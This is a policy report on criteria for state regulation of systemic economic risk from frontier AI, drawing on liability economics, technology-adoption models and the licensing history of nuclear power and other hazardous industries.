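# Criteria for state intervention against systemic economic risk from frontier AI, compared with other hazardous industries

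## Systemic economic risk and the ways a state can intervene

Most governments let companies sell new products without prior approval and leave the courts to deal with any harm afterwards. They make exceptions for a few industries, including nuclear power, civil aviation, medicines and banking, where officials license, test or continuously monitor firms before anything goes wrong. Legislators, central banks and AI companies now disagree over whether the most capable AI models should be among the exceptions. One reason to include them is that a model's failure or misuse could damage the whole economy. When is that danger serious enough to justify strong rules, and what can governments learn from the older industries about which rules to choose?

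The heads of three leading AI companies have each chosen a different precedent for oversight. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a counterpart to the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft, with the power from its first day to block a model's release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers something like FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms police themselves under federal oversight. It would begin with voluntary reviews, which could later become conditions for entering the market. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants a US-led forum, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to certify countries and companies. According to Axios, all three are concerned with models that could create "catastrophic or strategic risk", which overlaps with the risk of economy-wide damage but is not identical to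 it.

### What makes a risk systemic

Systemic economic risk is the risk that one failure spreads through shared dependence, contracts or lost confidence until it damages the wider economy. The idea comes from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 governments wanted to identify institutions that could bring down the rest. The IMF, BIS and FSB responded with *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), which defines a systemic event as a disruption to financial services that is caused by an impairment of all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy, meaning the production and sale of ordinary goods and services. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) defines *systemic risk* in nearly the same words in its Handbook.

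Under this definition, an event that harms banks but not the real economy is not systemic. A fall in wealth, such as a collapse in share prices that leads people to spend less, counts only if it also disrupts some financial service, for instance by weakening banks until they lend less. The definition is based on the economic concept of a negative externality. Each institution weighs its own risks against its own returns and has little reason to consider the harm its failure would cause everyone else.

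Many large losses do not spread through the economy. *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (Rodríguez Fernández, 2026) describes the 2019 breach at Capital One, a US bank, which exposed 106 million customer records and led to an $80 million penalty and a $190 million settlement. The breach harmed the bank and its customers, but other banks kept operating.

Suppose a hundred banks each have a payment outage on one day in a hundred. If each bank ran its own software and the failures were independent, an average of one bank would be down each day, and the chance of ten or more failing on the same day would be less than one in ten million. If all hundred relied on software from a single supplier and failed together, the average would still be one bank a day, but on one day in a hundred nobody could use any of the banks to pay wages or settle invoices. An inspector who checked the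 banks one at a time would find the same failure rate in both cases.

When all banks share one software supplier, adding more banks does not reduce the share that are down on the worst days, which stays at 100 per cent. If their software were independent, that share would shrink towards one per cent as the number of banks grew. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) derives the same result for AI agents, models that take actions instead of only producing text or predictions. When many agents run on one underlying model, adding agents cannot reduce the expected shortfall (the average loss across the worst cases) below a certain floor. The result assumes that the shared model can fail for all the agents at once, and how often this happens in practice is an empirical question.

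The failure of a common supplier is only one way that financial trouble can spread. *Systemic Risk and the Financial System* distinguishes a "tsunami" model of systemic risk from a "domino" model. The supplier's failure fits the tsunami model because it affects every bank at once. In the domino model, trouble spreads through contracts, as when a firm defaults, its lenders cannot pay their own creditors, and those creditors default in turn. Lost confidence can also spread trouble without a common shock or a chain of defaults, as in the runs that the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2023) describes, in which panicked investors pull money from a whole class of institutions.

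None of this sets a precise threshold. An hour without payments is a nuisance, but a week might cause a recession. The 2009 guidance treats systemic importance as a matter of degree that depends on economic conditions, because in a weak economy even a fairly unimportant failure can set off a general loss of confidence.

Job loss from AI falls outside the definition of systemic risk, though it may be a greater challenge than anything in the financial system, as Mendonca and Baily (2026) believe in *Lenny Mendonca & Martin Neil Baily see looming worker displacement*. Workers could lose their jobs because AI works well and employers adopt it, without any initial failure that spreads damage. The policies for dealing with job loss, such as retraining, taxes and income support, also have little in common with the rules for reactors or banks.

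### Frontier models and their developers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains them. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. They work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

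Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, defined the term more narrowly for lawmaking, as highly capable models, adaptable to many tasks, that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They chose "could" because they wanted precautions to start before anyone knew whether a particular model was dangerous. They therefore suggested the amount of computing power used in training as a first filter, since a developer knows it before there is a finished model to test. Laws now usually identify frontier models this way. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that good data and clever algorithms can produce a leading model with less computation. Computing power is also, at best, a guide to what a model can do, but economic risk depends on how many firms rely on it too, so a cheap, older model used in a hundred payment systems might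 pose more economic risk than the newest one.

In 2023 the same authors thought that the models then on the market did not yet appear to have capabilities this severe. That judgement is now dated. In its July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England describes frontier models as increasingly able to find and exploit software vulnerabilities, at greater scale and over several stages of an attack.

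### Three routes to economic damage

Models can cause attacks or accidents. In August 2026 the Financial Stability Board (2026), which coordinates national financial regulators, published a letter in which its chair, Andrew Bailey, called the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk the most immediate concern. This risk also spreads through shared suppliers, though less directly. As Rodríguez Fernández points out, banks run the same few operating systems, browsers and payment networks, so a single newly found flaw could expose dozens or hundreds of them together. The Bank of England expects firms to have to patch their systems faster and more often in response, and a hurried patch can itself take a system down.

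Victims on this route may not be customers of any AI company, so choosing suppliers carefully gives them only limited protection. The European Systemic Risk Board, whose July warning appears in PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026), expects frontier models to favour attackers in the short to medium term and to strengthen defences eventually, but it is unclear how long attackers will keep the advantage. Accidents can also happen without an attacker. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI, treats the interaction of agents from different firms, such as two investment banks, as a separate class of risk because problems can arise between agents.

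A separate danger is that a model many firms rely on fails or is withdrawn, which can happen without any misbehaviour by the model. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned businesses that the restrictions could affect any internal tool or automated agent that sent requests to the models. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that access was restored by 1 July, after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to give federal authorities future models for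 testing before release.

The government said it feared that hostile actors would get around the models' safeguards. An attempt to prevent attacks therefore led to a withdrawal, and a regulator with the power to stop a model has to consider both the risk of attacks and the effects of withdrawal. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so customers could switch to them. Whether customers would have an alternative in a worse case is disputed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes widespread reliance on a few models as a source of single points of failure across healthcare, finance and education, and adds that separately built models may share weaknesses because they come to process information in similar ways. By contrast, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* states that most companies that build applications on AI models keep a backup from another provider ready,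 so one provider's failure would not stop them all. The two accounts are compatible, because a backup protects against an outage at one provider but not against a weakness that the backup shares.

Individual firms are badly placed to address this risk. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that a bank can neither see the whole industry's dependence on a shared supplier nor reduce it through its own controls. The trade body UK Finance notes that even a precautionary shutdown of a shared service by its supplier could disrupt many firms at once.

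Another risk is that an AI developer collapses financially, even though its models may work perfectly. Chipmakers and cloud companies invest in smaller AI firms, which spend the money on chips and computing from those same investors. If the AI firms do not earn enough from their customers, they miss payments. The investors then lose both their stake and their sales, and those who lent money for the data centres may not be repaid. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) reports the Federal Reserve's November estimate that the largest US bank groups have close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology firms, data centre developers, related financing vehicles and utilities. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) quotes the Bank of England's warning the same month that "stress at individual firms can affect financing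 conditions for similar projects".

*After the AI Crash* (2026), a paper from Vanderbilt University, argues that a correction could look more like 2008 than the dot-com bust because the economy depends so heavily on AI investment and the financing is so opaque. Under the 2009 definition, a crash in AI shares would not be systemic unless it impaired lending or another financial service. Large cloud companies have done much of the borrowing and have other businesses to fall back on, so losses from a developer's failure would have to pass through them before reaching lenders.

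One route can lead to another. Bove suggests that the standing threat of another government shutdown could interfere with Anthropic's plan to sell shares, which would turn a problem of access into one of finance. The routes may still call for different remedies. Testing a model before release might catch a dangerous capability but would not reveal its owner's debts. Spare suppliers help a bank through an outage but do not protect it from an attacker who uses somebody else's model. One proposal for financial failure, discussed in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), is to impose duties that grow with a company's systemic importance, as they do for the largest banks. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) goes much further and favours public ownership, with AI run somewhat like a water or electricity utility.

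### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

Short of taking a company over, a state has roughly six ways to intervene. In order of how much freedom they take from the developer:

- Disclosure: the law makes a developer publish or report its safety plans, test results and accidents, and leaves others to react.
- Audit: independent examiners check the developer's claims against its records and its models.
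- Liability and required insurance: courts make the developer pay for harm after it occurs, and an insurance rule makes the developer show in advance that the money is there.
- Supervision: officials watch the firm continuously, demand information when they want it and use their judgement to order changes.
- Licensing: the law forbids an activity or product until an authority has approved it.
- The power to halt or withdraw: an authority stops a product's release or takes it off the market, even if it had earlier allowed it.

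All of these except liability are forms of advance regulation, rules that apply before any harm occurs. The order is approximate, because a ruinous damages award can hurt a company more than a lenient licence, and much depends on detail. For audits, an essay from the Council on Foreign Relations argues that evaluators need both several years of secure funding and access to systems the companies have not released, and that any agreement should tie the two together. An auditor without that access sees only the finished product. Insurance works less well where losses are systemic, because insurers rely on claims that arrive separately. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives the example of a single appeal court ruling that widens developers' liability and raises losses across many policies at once.

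Supervision can extend beyond AI developers. Britain's Critical Third Parties regime lets financial regulators oversee the outside suppliers on which banks depend, and *The AI Resilience Gap* anticipates that it will cover major AI and cloud providers. Such oversight addresses banks' dependence on the same suppliers more directly than licensing each new model would.

Even the strongest power has some support inside the industry. Anthropic objected to the June order, but in the same statement it accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked at AI companies, concluded that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. They left licensing as an option and warned against both stifling innovation and moving too slowly.

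Choosing among these instruments requires several kinds of evidence. Economic theory offers conditions, seven in this report's version, under which strong intervention is worth its cost. Nuclear power, aviation, medicines, chemicals and banking have long records of licences, tests, insurance and state guarantees. AI laws and bills contain the thresholds that legislators have adopted or proposed so far. Evidence about the technology itself includes tests of what models can do, accounts of incidents and outages, and data on how much the economy depends on a few developers. Finally, there are arguments by analogy about which of the older industries AI most resembles.

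## Economic theory on when to regulate before harm occurs

When a company's product might hurt people, economists usually start with the simplest remedy: making the company pay for any harm it causes. A company that expects to pay for all its accidents will keep spending on safety as long as an extra dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected damage. This level of spending is also best for society, and no official has to calculate it. Anyone who proposes advance regulation therefore has to explain why liability would not be enough.

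### Liability compared with regulation

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), an influential paper by the Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell, compares holding companies liable after harm occurs with regulating them beforehand. It appeared as a journal article in 1984. Which method works better depends on four things: whether the company or the state knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to administer.

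Companies tend to know their own operations better than officials do. This favours liability, which leaves each company to choose its own precautions. But a public agency may know more about risks that take expert knowledge to judge, such as whether a chemical causes cancer. With frontier AI, who knows more depends on the risk. A developer knows most about its own model, but finding out how many banks rely on that model requires information from across the banking industry.

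Liability is also cheap to administer when accidents are rare, because courts do nothing until somebody suffers harm, while a regulator has to pay its inspectors every year. But litigation is expensive. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

These considerations can pull in different directions, and Shavell weighed three of them together, leaving out administrative cost, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Each company in the model knows how much harm an accident of its own would cause. The regulator knows only how harm varies across companies in general, so it has to set one standard of care for everybody. Under liability alone, a company chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

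x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as the company's spending x rises, q is the chance that victims sue, h is the harm and y is everything the company owns. The term min(h, y) is the smaller of h and y, since victims cannot collect more than the company has. The best outcome for society would come from minimising x + p(x) × h instead. The two expressions match only if a lawsuit is certain and the company can pay in full.

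In Shavell's numerical example, accidents cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. The best uniform standard makes every company spend $86.12 on care, which is too much for the safer companies and too little for the more dangerous ones. Liability alone does better than this standard if companies have assets of $80,000 and victims sue 90 per cent of the time, or if the figures are $70,000 and 65 per cent. At $60,000 and 50 per cent, the standard does better because companies are too unlikely to pay for the full harm they cause.

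The best policy is often to use both liability and regulation. In the $80,000 case, the regulator can lower its standard to $70, which affects only the few safest companies, because the rest already spend more than that to avoid paying damages. Weak liability is therefore a reason for some regulation, but not always for strict regulation. The regulator has to ignore liability when setting its standard only if liability is very weak, as in the $60,000 case.

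### When the company cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it could not pay for all the harm it might cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the company can lose only its $100 million, so it may build the plant when it should not, or spend too little on safety.

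Suppose that an AI developer worth $50 billion runs a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion a year. Victims could recover at most the company's full value, so its expected payment is at most 0.001 × $50 billion, or $50 million a year, a twentieth of the expected harm. The true figure is probably lower, because much of a developer's market value reflects expected future profit, which the disaster would wipe out.

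Suppose also that a safety measure would halve the chance of disaster. It would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth buying for anything less than that. Under strict liability, where the company pays however careful it has been, the measure saves the company only $25 million a year. A negligence rule, which lets a careful company off entirely, gives a stronger incentive, as Shavell proves more generally. If courts regard the measure as part of proper care, adopting it frees the company from its whole $50 million of expected liability. But the company would still reject the measure if it cost $200 million. The negligence rule also works only if courts know what proper care is, which is hard to determine for a technology that changes every few months.

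The economic model includes only a narrow range of motives. Managers may also care about their reputations or other people, and prison deters them in a way that bankruptcy does not. These motives could make a developer more careful than the model predicts, though it is hard to say by how much.

The chance of escaping liability widens the gap. If victims had a 50 per cent chance of holding the developer responsible, its expected payment would fall to $25 million. The usual correction is to raise damages in proportion, so that a company with a 50 per cent chance of escape pays double when a court holds it responsible. Doubling damages would not help here, because a company that cannot pay $1 trillion cannot pay $2 trillion.

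AI developers could escape liability for harm involving their models. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives out false health information, the local company may well be liable, but the law is unsettled on whether the American developer is too. A cyberattack would be even harder to trace to the model used in it.

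Before turning to regulation, the state could try to make the threat of paying more credible. Shavell goes through several ways to do this:

- It could require insurance. A fair premium for the imaginary developer would be $1 billion a year, the full expected harm, so the developer would go ahead only if its model was worth the risk. But insurance encourages care only if the insurer can see how careful the company is and adjust the premium. If it cannot, a fully insured company has less reason to be careful than one with its own assets at stake.
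- It could require companies to own a minimum amount. Here that would mean $1 trillion, which would shut out developers that were willing to pay for the expected harm.
- It could extend liability to others with money and some control over the company, such as a parent company. In the AI industry these might include large investors.
- It could threaten managers with criminal penalties, though these are costly to impose.

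Safety regulation also has a gap, because it tells a company how to carry on an activity but does not make the company pay for the danger that remains. Suppose the developer's model earns it $300 million a year and would still cause $600 million a year in expected harm under the best safety rules. If the developer obeys the rules and pays nothing more, it will release the model, and society will lose a net $300 million a year. To prevent this, the state needs to tax the activity, require insurance or forbid it.

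### Why a careful company with enough money still ignores systemic harm

These arguments concern companies that are too poor to pay damages or too hard to sue. Systemic risk creates a problem even when every company is careful and pays its own customers in full, because the harm from one company's failure depends on which others fail at the same time.

Suppose ten banks each have one outage a year. If a bank fails alone, its customers lose only $10 million because they can send their payments another way. They lose another $10 million for each other bank that is down at the same time. Nine of the banks run payments on the same AI model and fail together, so each bank's customers lose $90 million, or $810 million in all. The tenth bank uses a different model and fails on another day, so its customers lose $10 million.

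Then the tenth bank switches to the popular model. It has no more outages than before, but all ten banks now fail together. The customers of each bank lose $100 million, which raises the yearly total from $820 million to $1 billion. Of the extra $180 million, the tenth bank pays $90 million to its own customers, and the other nine banks pay $10 million each, though they have changed nothing. If switching saves the tenth bank $120 million a year, it will switch, and the economy as a whole will be $60 million a year worse off.

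Liability handles this poorly. If any one of the ten banks had not failed, the day's loss would have been $810 million instead of $1 billion, so each bank's failure adds $190 million. To give every bank the right incentive, a court would have to charge each one $190 million, for a total of $1.9 billion on a $1 billion loss. Courts do not ordinarily award more than victims have lost, and they often refuse to compensate purely financial losses at all. A regulator would instead have to look at all ten banks together and then limit how many use the same model, tax the use of the popular model, or require the banks to keep a real alternative ready.

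In Shavell's model, the harm depends only on the company that causes it, so this reason for intervention adds to the original four considerations. It also points to different rules, because part of the problem lies in the choices of the developer's customers, while Shavell's argument applies mainly to the developer.

### How fast to adopt a technology that may turn out badly

The discussion so far has assumed that the size of the risk is known. With a new technology it is not, and the state has to decide how far to let the technology spread in the meantime. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models this decision. Each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, after which it does lasting damage wherever companies still use it, and some sectors will be unable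 to switch back. The paper assumes that the damage grows in proportion to the technology's power, because a more capable tool does more harm in the wrong hands. Its examples of harm include AI-aided cyberattacks that disrupt production in many sectors.

With simpler symbols than theirs, a sector should adopt the new technology when

B − A > d × k × [A/(r − a) + (D − B)/(r − b)]

A and B are the sector's yearly output with the old and the new technology, and a and b are their growth rates. D is the yearly damage after a disaster, r is society's discount rate, d is the current estimate of the chance that disaster strikes this year, and k is the chance that the sector then cannot switch back. The left side is this year's gain from adopting the new technology. The right side is the expected cost of being unable to switch back, which is the old output lost for good plus the damage in excess of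 the new output. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that this damage is at least as large as the new output and that r is greater than b.

As long as no disaster happens, people become more confident that none is coming. Adoption should therefore begin in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and spread to the others later, usually slowly at first and then faster. Without regulation, companies adopt AI too fast because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms.

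Acemoglu and Lensman's most surprising result is that a more promising technology can justify slower adoption. Suppose A is 100, B is 110, D is 150, the discount rate is 5 per cent, the old technology grows at 1 per cent a year and half of all sectors would get stuck. If the new technology grows at 3 per cent a year, a sector should adopt it once the yearly chance of disaster is below about 0.44 per cent. At 4 per cent growth, the chance has to be below 0.31 per cent. Faster growth makes a future disaster bigger. It also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the present, so a few years' delay matters relatively little. Faster growth also widens the new technology's lead over the old one, which is a reason to adopt sooner, but they show that this effect can outweigh the other two only in the short run.

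The best policy in their economic model is a set of taxes that differ by sector, which is quite unlike licensing each new AI model. If the state cannot set such taxes, it can still do some good by banning the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low. For systemic risk, this would mean keeping a new AI model out of payment systems for a while but letting advertisers use it at once.

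Several changes to the assumptions would overturn the case for delay. If every sector could switch back, k would be zero and any sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better. If a disaster did only mild damage, keeping the technology might be worthwhile even afterwards. A more doubtful assumption, which Acemoglu and Lensman adopted for simplicity, is that people learn about the danger just by waiting.

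Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms come to light only through use. Suppose full adoption brings $1 billion of benefits a year, there is a 40 per cent chance that it also does $3 billion of harm a year, and the first year reveals whether it does. The first year has an expected loss of $200 million. If the state can stop AI use after a bad result, the second year has a 60 per cent chance of bringing $1 billion, or $600 million on average, and the two years together have an expected gain of $400 million. If use cannot be stopped, the second year still carries a 40 per cent chance of a $2 billion net loss, and the two years together have an expected loss of $400 million.

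A smaller trial can still be worthwhile when adoption is irreversible. In a version of the same example where the decision is permanent and the chance of harm is 34 per cent, the best plan is to adopt AI at about half scale in the first year.

The kind of learning that applies depends on the danger. Before anyone adopts a model, a laboratory can test whether it is able to break into computer networks, which fits Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption fairly well. The effects of many firms depending on the same model show up only in use, as Gans assumes, but a small trial would reveal little about them. If one bank in a hundred tries a new model, its outages look like any other bank's. The danger appears only when most banks have adopted the model, and by then it may be hard to switch back.

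### Growth against catastrophe

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a dollar of damage cancels out a dollar of output. That may be reasonable for a recession but not for human extinction, which the Stanford economist Charles Jones examined in a 2023 paper. In his model, AI makes the whole economy grow faster but has a small chance of killing everyone. Whether the growth is worth the risk depends heavily on how averse people are to risk and on whether there is an upper limit to the wellbeing that consumption can bring.

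A simplified example shows why. Extinction has a wellbeing score of 0, life at today's incomes has a score of 6, and AI will either multiply incomes by ten or kill everybody. If wellbeing rises with the natural logarithm of income, a common assumption under which each doubling of income adds the same amount, the richer life scores about 8.3. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of extinction is below 28 per cent. If incomes could rise without limit, almost any risk would be acceptable.

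Under another common formula, extra income loses its value faster, and no amount of money could raise the score above 7. A tenfold income then scores 6.9, and the highest acceptable risk falls to 13 per cent. Even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 14 per cent. Benefits other than money can justify a much higher risk. If AI also doubled people's lifespans, the score of success would double to 13.8, and people with the same attitude to income should accept a risk of up to 57 per cent.

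These percentages do not apply to systemic economic risk, since people survive even a severe depression, but the idea that money matters less to richer people still does. Losing $1 trillion in a collapsing economy therefore hurts more than gaining $1 trillion in a booming one helps. As a result, the $1 billion of expected yearly harm in the developer example underestimates what people would give up to avoid the danger.

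### Reasons for the state to hold back

Even where liability fails, regulation may be no better. A regulator has to know which models are dangerous, and in *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) doubts that testing them before release can show this, because the risks are too broad, people use models in too many ways, and the technology moves too fast. If so, the regulator would, in Shavell's terms, be setting its single standard with a poor idea of the average risk.

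Rules about models also go out of date. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that many legal thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which got much of their ability from a later stage of training than the drafters had in mind. A fixed threshold also becomes too broad over time, covering ordinary models from small companies that may be unable to comply. Ball would regulate the leading companies as a whole rather than their individual models.

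An industry can capture its regulator, so that the regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. This can happen through rules that small companies cannot afford, which may suit large ones, or through close supervision if officials depend on the companies for information and later jobs. Shavell accepts that pressure from interest groups influences real choices between liability and regulation. The danger of capture is probably greater where only a few companies understand the technology, as with frontier AI. Regulation can still be useful, but this danger lowers its expected benefit.

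Intervention can also reduce innovation. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo, who found that patents on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a possible extension of product liability. The inventors feared liability, supposedly a lighter instrument than regulation, though opponents of regulation can still use the finding as a warning. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that when an invention benefits society more than its inventor, safety standards set in advance can encourage innovation by making lawsuits less of a threat, and in some situations they would exempt companies that meet the standard from liability altogether.

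Ball proposes something similar for AI. Developers could opt into oversight by government-authorised private bodies, and in return could not be sued for their customers' misuse of their models. This gives up the combination of regulation and liability that Shavell found best in many cases. The value of the exchange depends on how good the private overseers are, because certified developers would have less to fear from the courts.

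Koonin's strongest argument is that if a government restrains developers at home while foreign developers carry on, the country loses the benefits but keeps much of the danger. Koonin thinks a treaty would not solve this, because AI training leaves no trace that inspectors could recognise and every country has reasons to cheat. Ball is more optimistic about domestic rules, since only a few companies build frontier models and they are easy to identify in law.

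The foreign-developer argument is a serious objection to relying on domestic licences to protect against cyberattacks, because attackers can use a foreign model. It is a weak objection to rules on which AI models domestic banks rely on, and Koonin accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders.

The state might also wait before regulating, since a bad law can be as hard to reverse as a bad technology. Acemoglu and Lensman would have companies delay adoption for much the same reason. But a government may learn nothing by waiting. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends that governments regulate new technologies with rules they can adjust as they learn, because these technologies are poorly understood, change quickly and could cause extreme losses. Duties to report accidents and test results fit this approach well because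 they produce information and are fairly easy to change.

### Seven criteria for strong intervention

These arguments lead to seven conditions for strong intervention, meaning close supervision, licences or the power to halt a product. Three come directly from Shavell and the other four are additions.

1. Losses exceed the firm's means. A company that cannot pay for a disaster has too little reason to prevent it. This is Shavell's point about ability to pay.
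2. Harm spreads to outsiders. Customers who understand a risk can demand a lower price or go elsewhere, but people outside the contract cannot. Shavell's basic model already has victims of this kind. The addition is the harm that grows when companies fail together.
3. The firm may escape responsibility. Victims may be unable to trace the harm, prove who caused it or sue across a border. This is Shavell's point about lawsuits.
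4. Damage is too fast or too lasting to correct later. This addition comes from Acemoglu and Lensman and from Gans, whose results all depend on whether people can stop in time. Tran groups financial crises with attacks on critical infrastructure, as complex events that leave very little time to respond.
5. The state can tell safe from unsafe. Shavell asks who knows more, the company or the state. For a licence, it is not enough that officials know more than the company. They have to know enough to approve the right products and refuse the wrong ones.
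6. Cheaper measures do not suffice. Insurance, wider liability, disclosure or a spare supplier may remove most of the danger at less cost. This is an addition, although it draws on Shavell's review of remedies and on the point about administrative cost.
7. Benefits exceed costs. The harm that a rule prevents has to outweigh the cost of running it, the innovation it discourages and any damage from capture. Administrative cost is Shavell's, and the wider comparison is an addition.

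Inability to pay, harm to outsiders and escape from responsibility are separate reasons why liability fails, and any one of them can be enough if it is severe. The speed and permanence of harm make it dangerous to wait. Any one of the other three conditions can defeat the case for strong rules. For example, if officials cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one, a licence may delay safe models and give false comfort about dangerous ones, however large the possible loss.

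A risk can also meet the conditions for one instrument but not another. Officials who cannot judge whether a model is safe may still be able to count how many banks depend on it. They would then have a case for limiting that dependence, but not for licensing the model.

### Questions that need data

Whether frontier AI meets these conditions is an empirical question, and the answer can depend on small probabilities. In the example of the $50 billion developer, the company's expected payment is a twentieth of the expected harm whether the yearly chance of disaster is one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand. But at one in a hundred thousand, the expected harm is only $10 million a year, which might be less than the cost of the regulator's staff. The theory shows that the developer's incentives are poor, but not how much to spend correcting them.

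The probability of a disaster is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because an economy-wide failure caused by AI would have few or no precedents. Its possible size is easier to study, since it depends on how many companies use the same models and how quickly they could replace them. A government can then work out how likely a disaster would have to be for a rule's benefits to exceed its costs. The best evidence on whether officials can tell safe products from unsafe ones, and at what cost, comes from industries where they have been trying for decades.

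## Licensing and testing in nuclear power, aviation, medicines and chemicals

US officials have certified aircraft designs since 1927, reviewed new medicines for safety since 1938 and licensed privately owned reactors since the 1950s. In 1982 the European Community added rules for sites that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals. These industries differ greatly in what a company has to prove and how much of the checking it does itself.

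### Nuclear power

Most safety laws follow a disaster, but nuclear licensing began before a civilian nuclear industry existed. After the Second World War, the US government's first priority was to keep strict control of atomic technology and study its military uses, according to a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the field to private companies and required regulators to ensure "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* notes that Congress did not define the phrase and left its meaning to the regulator's expertise. The first regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission, also had the job of promoting nuclear power. The historians Mazuzan and Walker write that it persistently aimed to protect the public without imposing rules that would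 impede the industry's growth.

In the 1950s nobody had the data to calculate how likely a reactor accident was, so regulators made cautious assumptions about certain severe accidents and asked whether a reactor's design could cope with them. They also wanted several layers of protection, so that the public would stay safe if one failed.

A 1975 government study introduced probabilistic risk assessment, a way to estimate the probability of reactor core damage. Engineers list the events that could start an accident and multiply the frequency of each by the chance that the safety systems then fail. If a certain pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, this sequence damages the core once in 100,000 years on average. Adding the frequencies of all such sequences gives the core-damage frequency. The multiplication works only if the pipe and the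 cooling fail for unrelated reasons, but an earthquake could break both.

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) came under pressure to state how safe a plant had to be. In 1986 it adopted two numerical goals. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes. Guidance for new reactor types translates these goals into about five prompt deaths per ten million people a year and two cancer deaths per million. NRC staff also use a simpler benchmark, a core-damage frequency below one in 10,000 per reactor per year. At that limit, a fleet of about 95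 reactors would average roughly one damaged core a century.

An individual plant has to comply with the NRC's regulations, most of which concern engineering and operation, but it does not have to meet these numbers to get a licence. In 1990 the commissioners decided that the estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards, and told staff to use the goals to judge whether the regulations as a whole were strict enough. The numbers may become more important under Part 53, an optional route to a licence that the NRC approved in March 2026. Risk assessment is central to this route, and applicants propose their own measures of risk (Campbell 2026, in *Navigating Nuclear*).

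The NRC continues to inspect plants after they open. It usually bases two resident inspectors at each plant, and others visit during the year. *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026) quotes an NRC employee who said that inspectors had made significant safety findings that the plants had missed. It also reports a proposal to cut total inspection hours by 40 per cent, which would not affect the resident inspectors. The NRC is also losing experienced staff. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that an NRC commissioner told senators that 510 employees had left in 16 months and 59 had joined.

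Five large power reactors worldwide have suffered severe core melts in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, a higher rate than the US benchmark allows, though the Chernobyl design could not have obtained a US licence. The US record is one melt in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, but one event is only enough to conclude that the true rate probably lies between one in 200,000 and one in 900. The three Fukushima reactors failed within days of each other because the same tsunami cut off their power. Multiplying separate failure probabilities would miss this shared cause.

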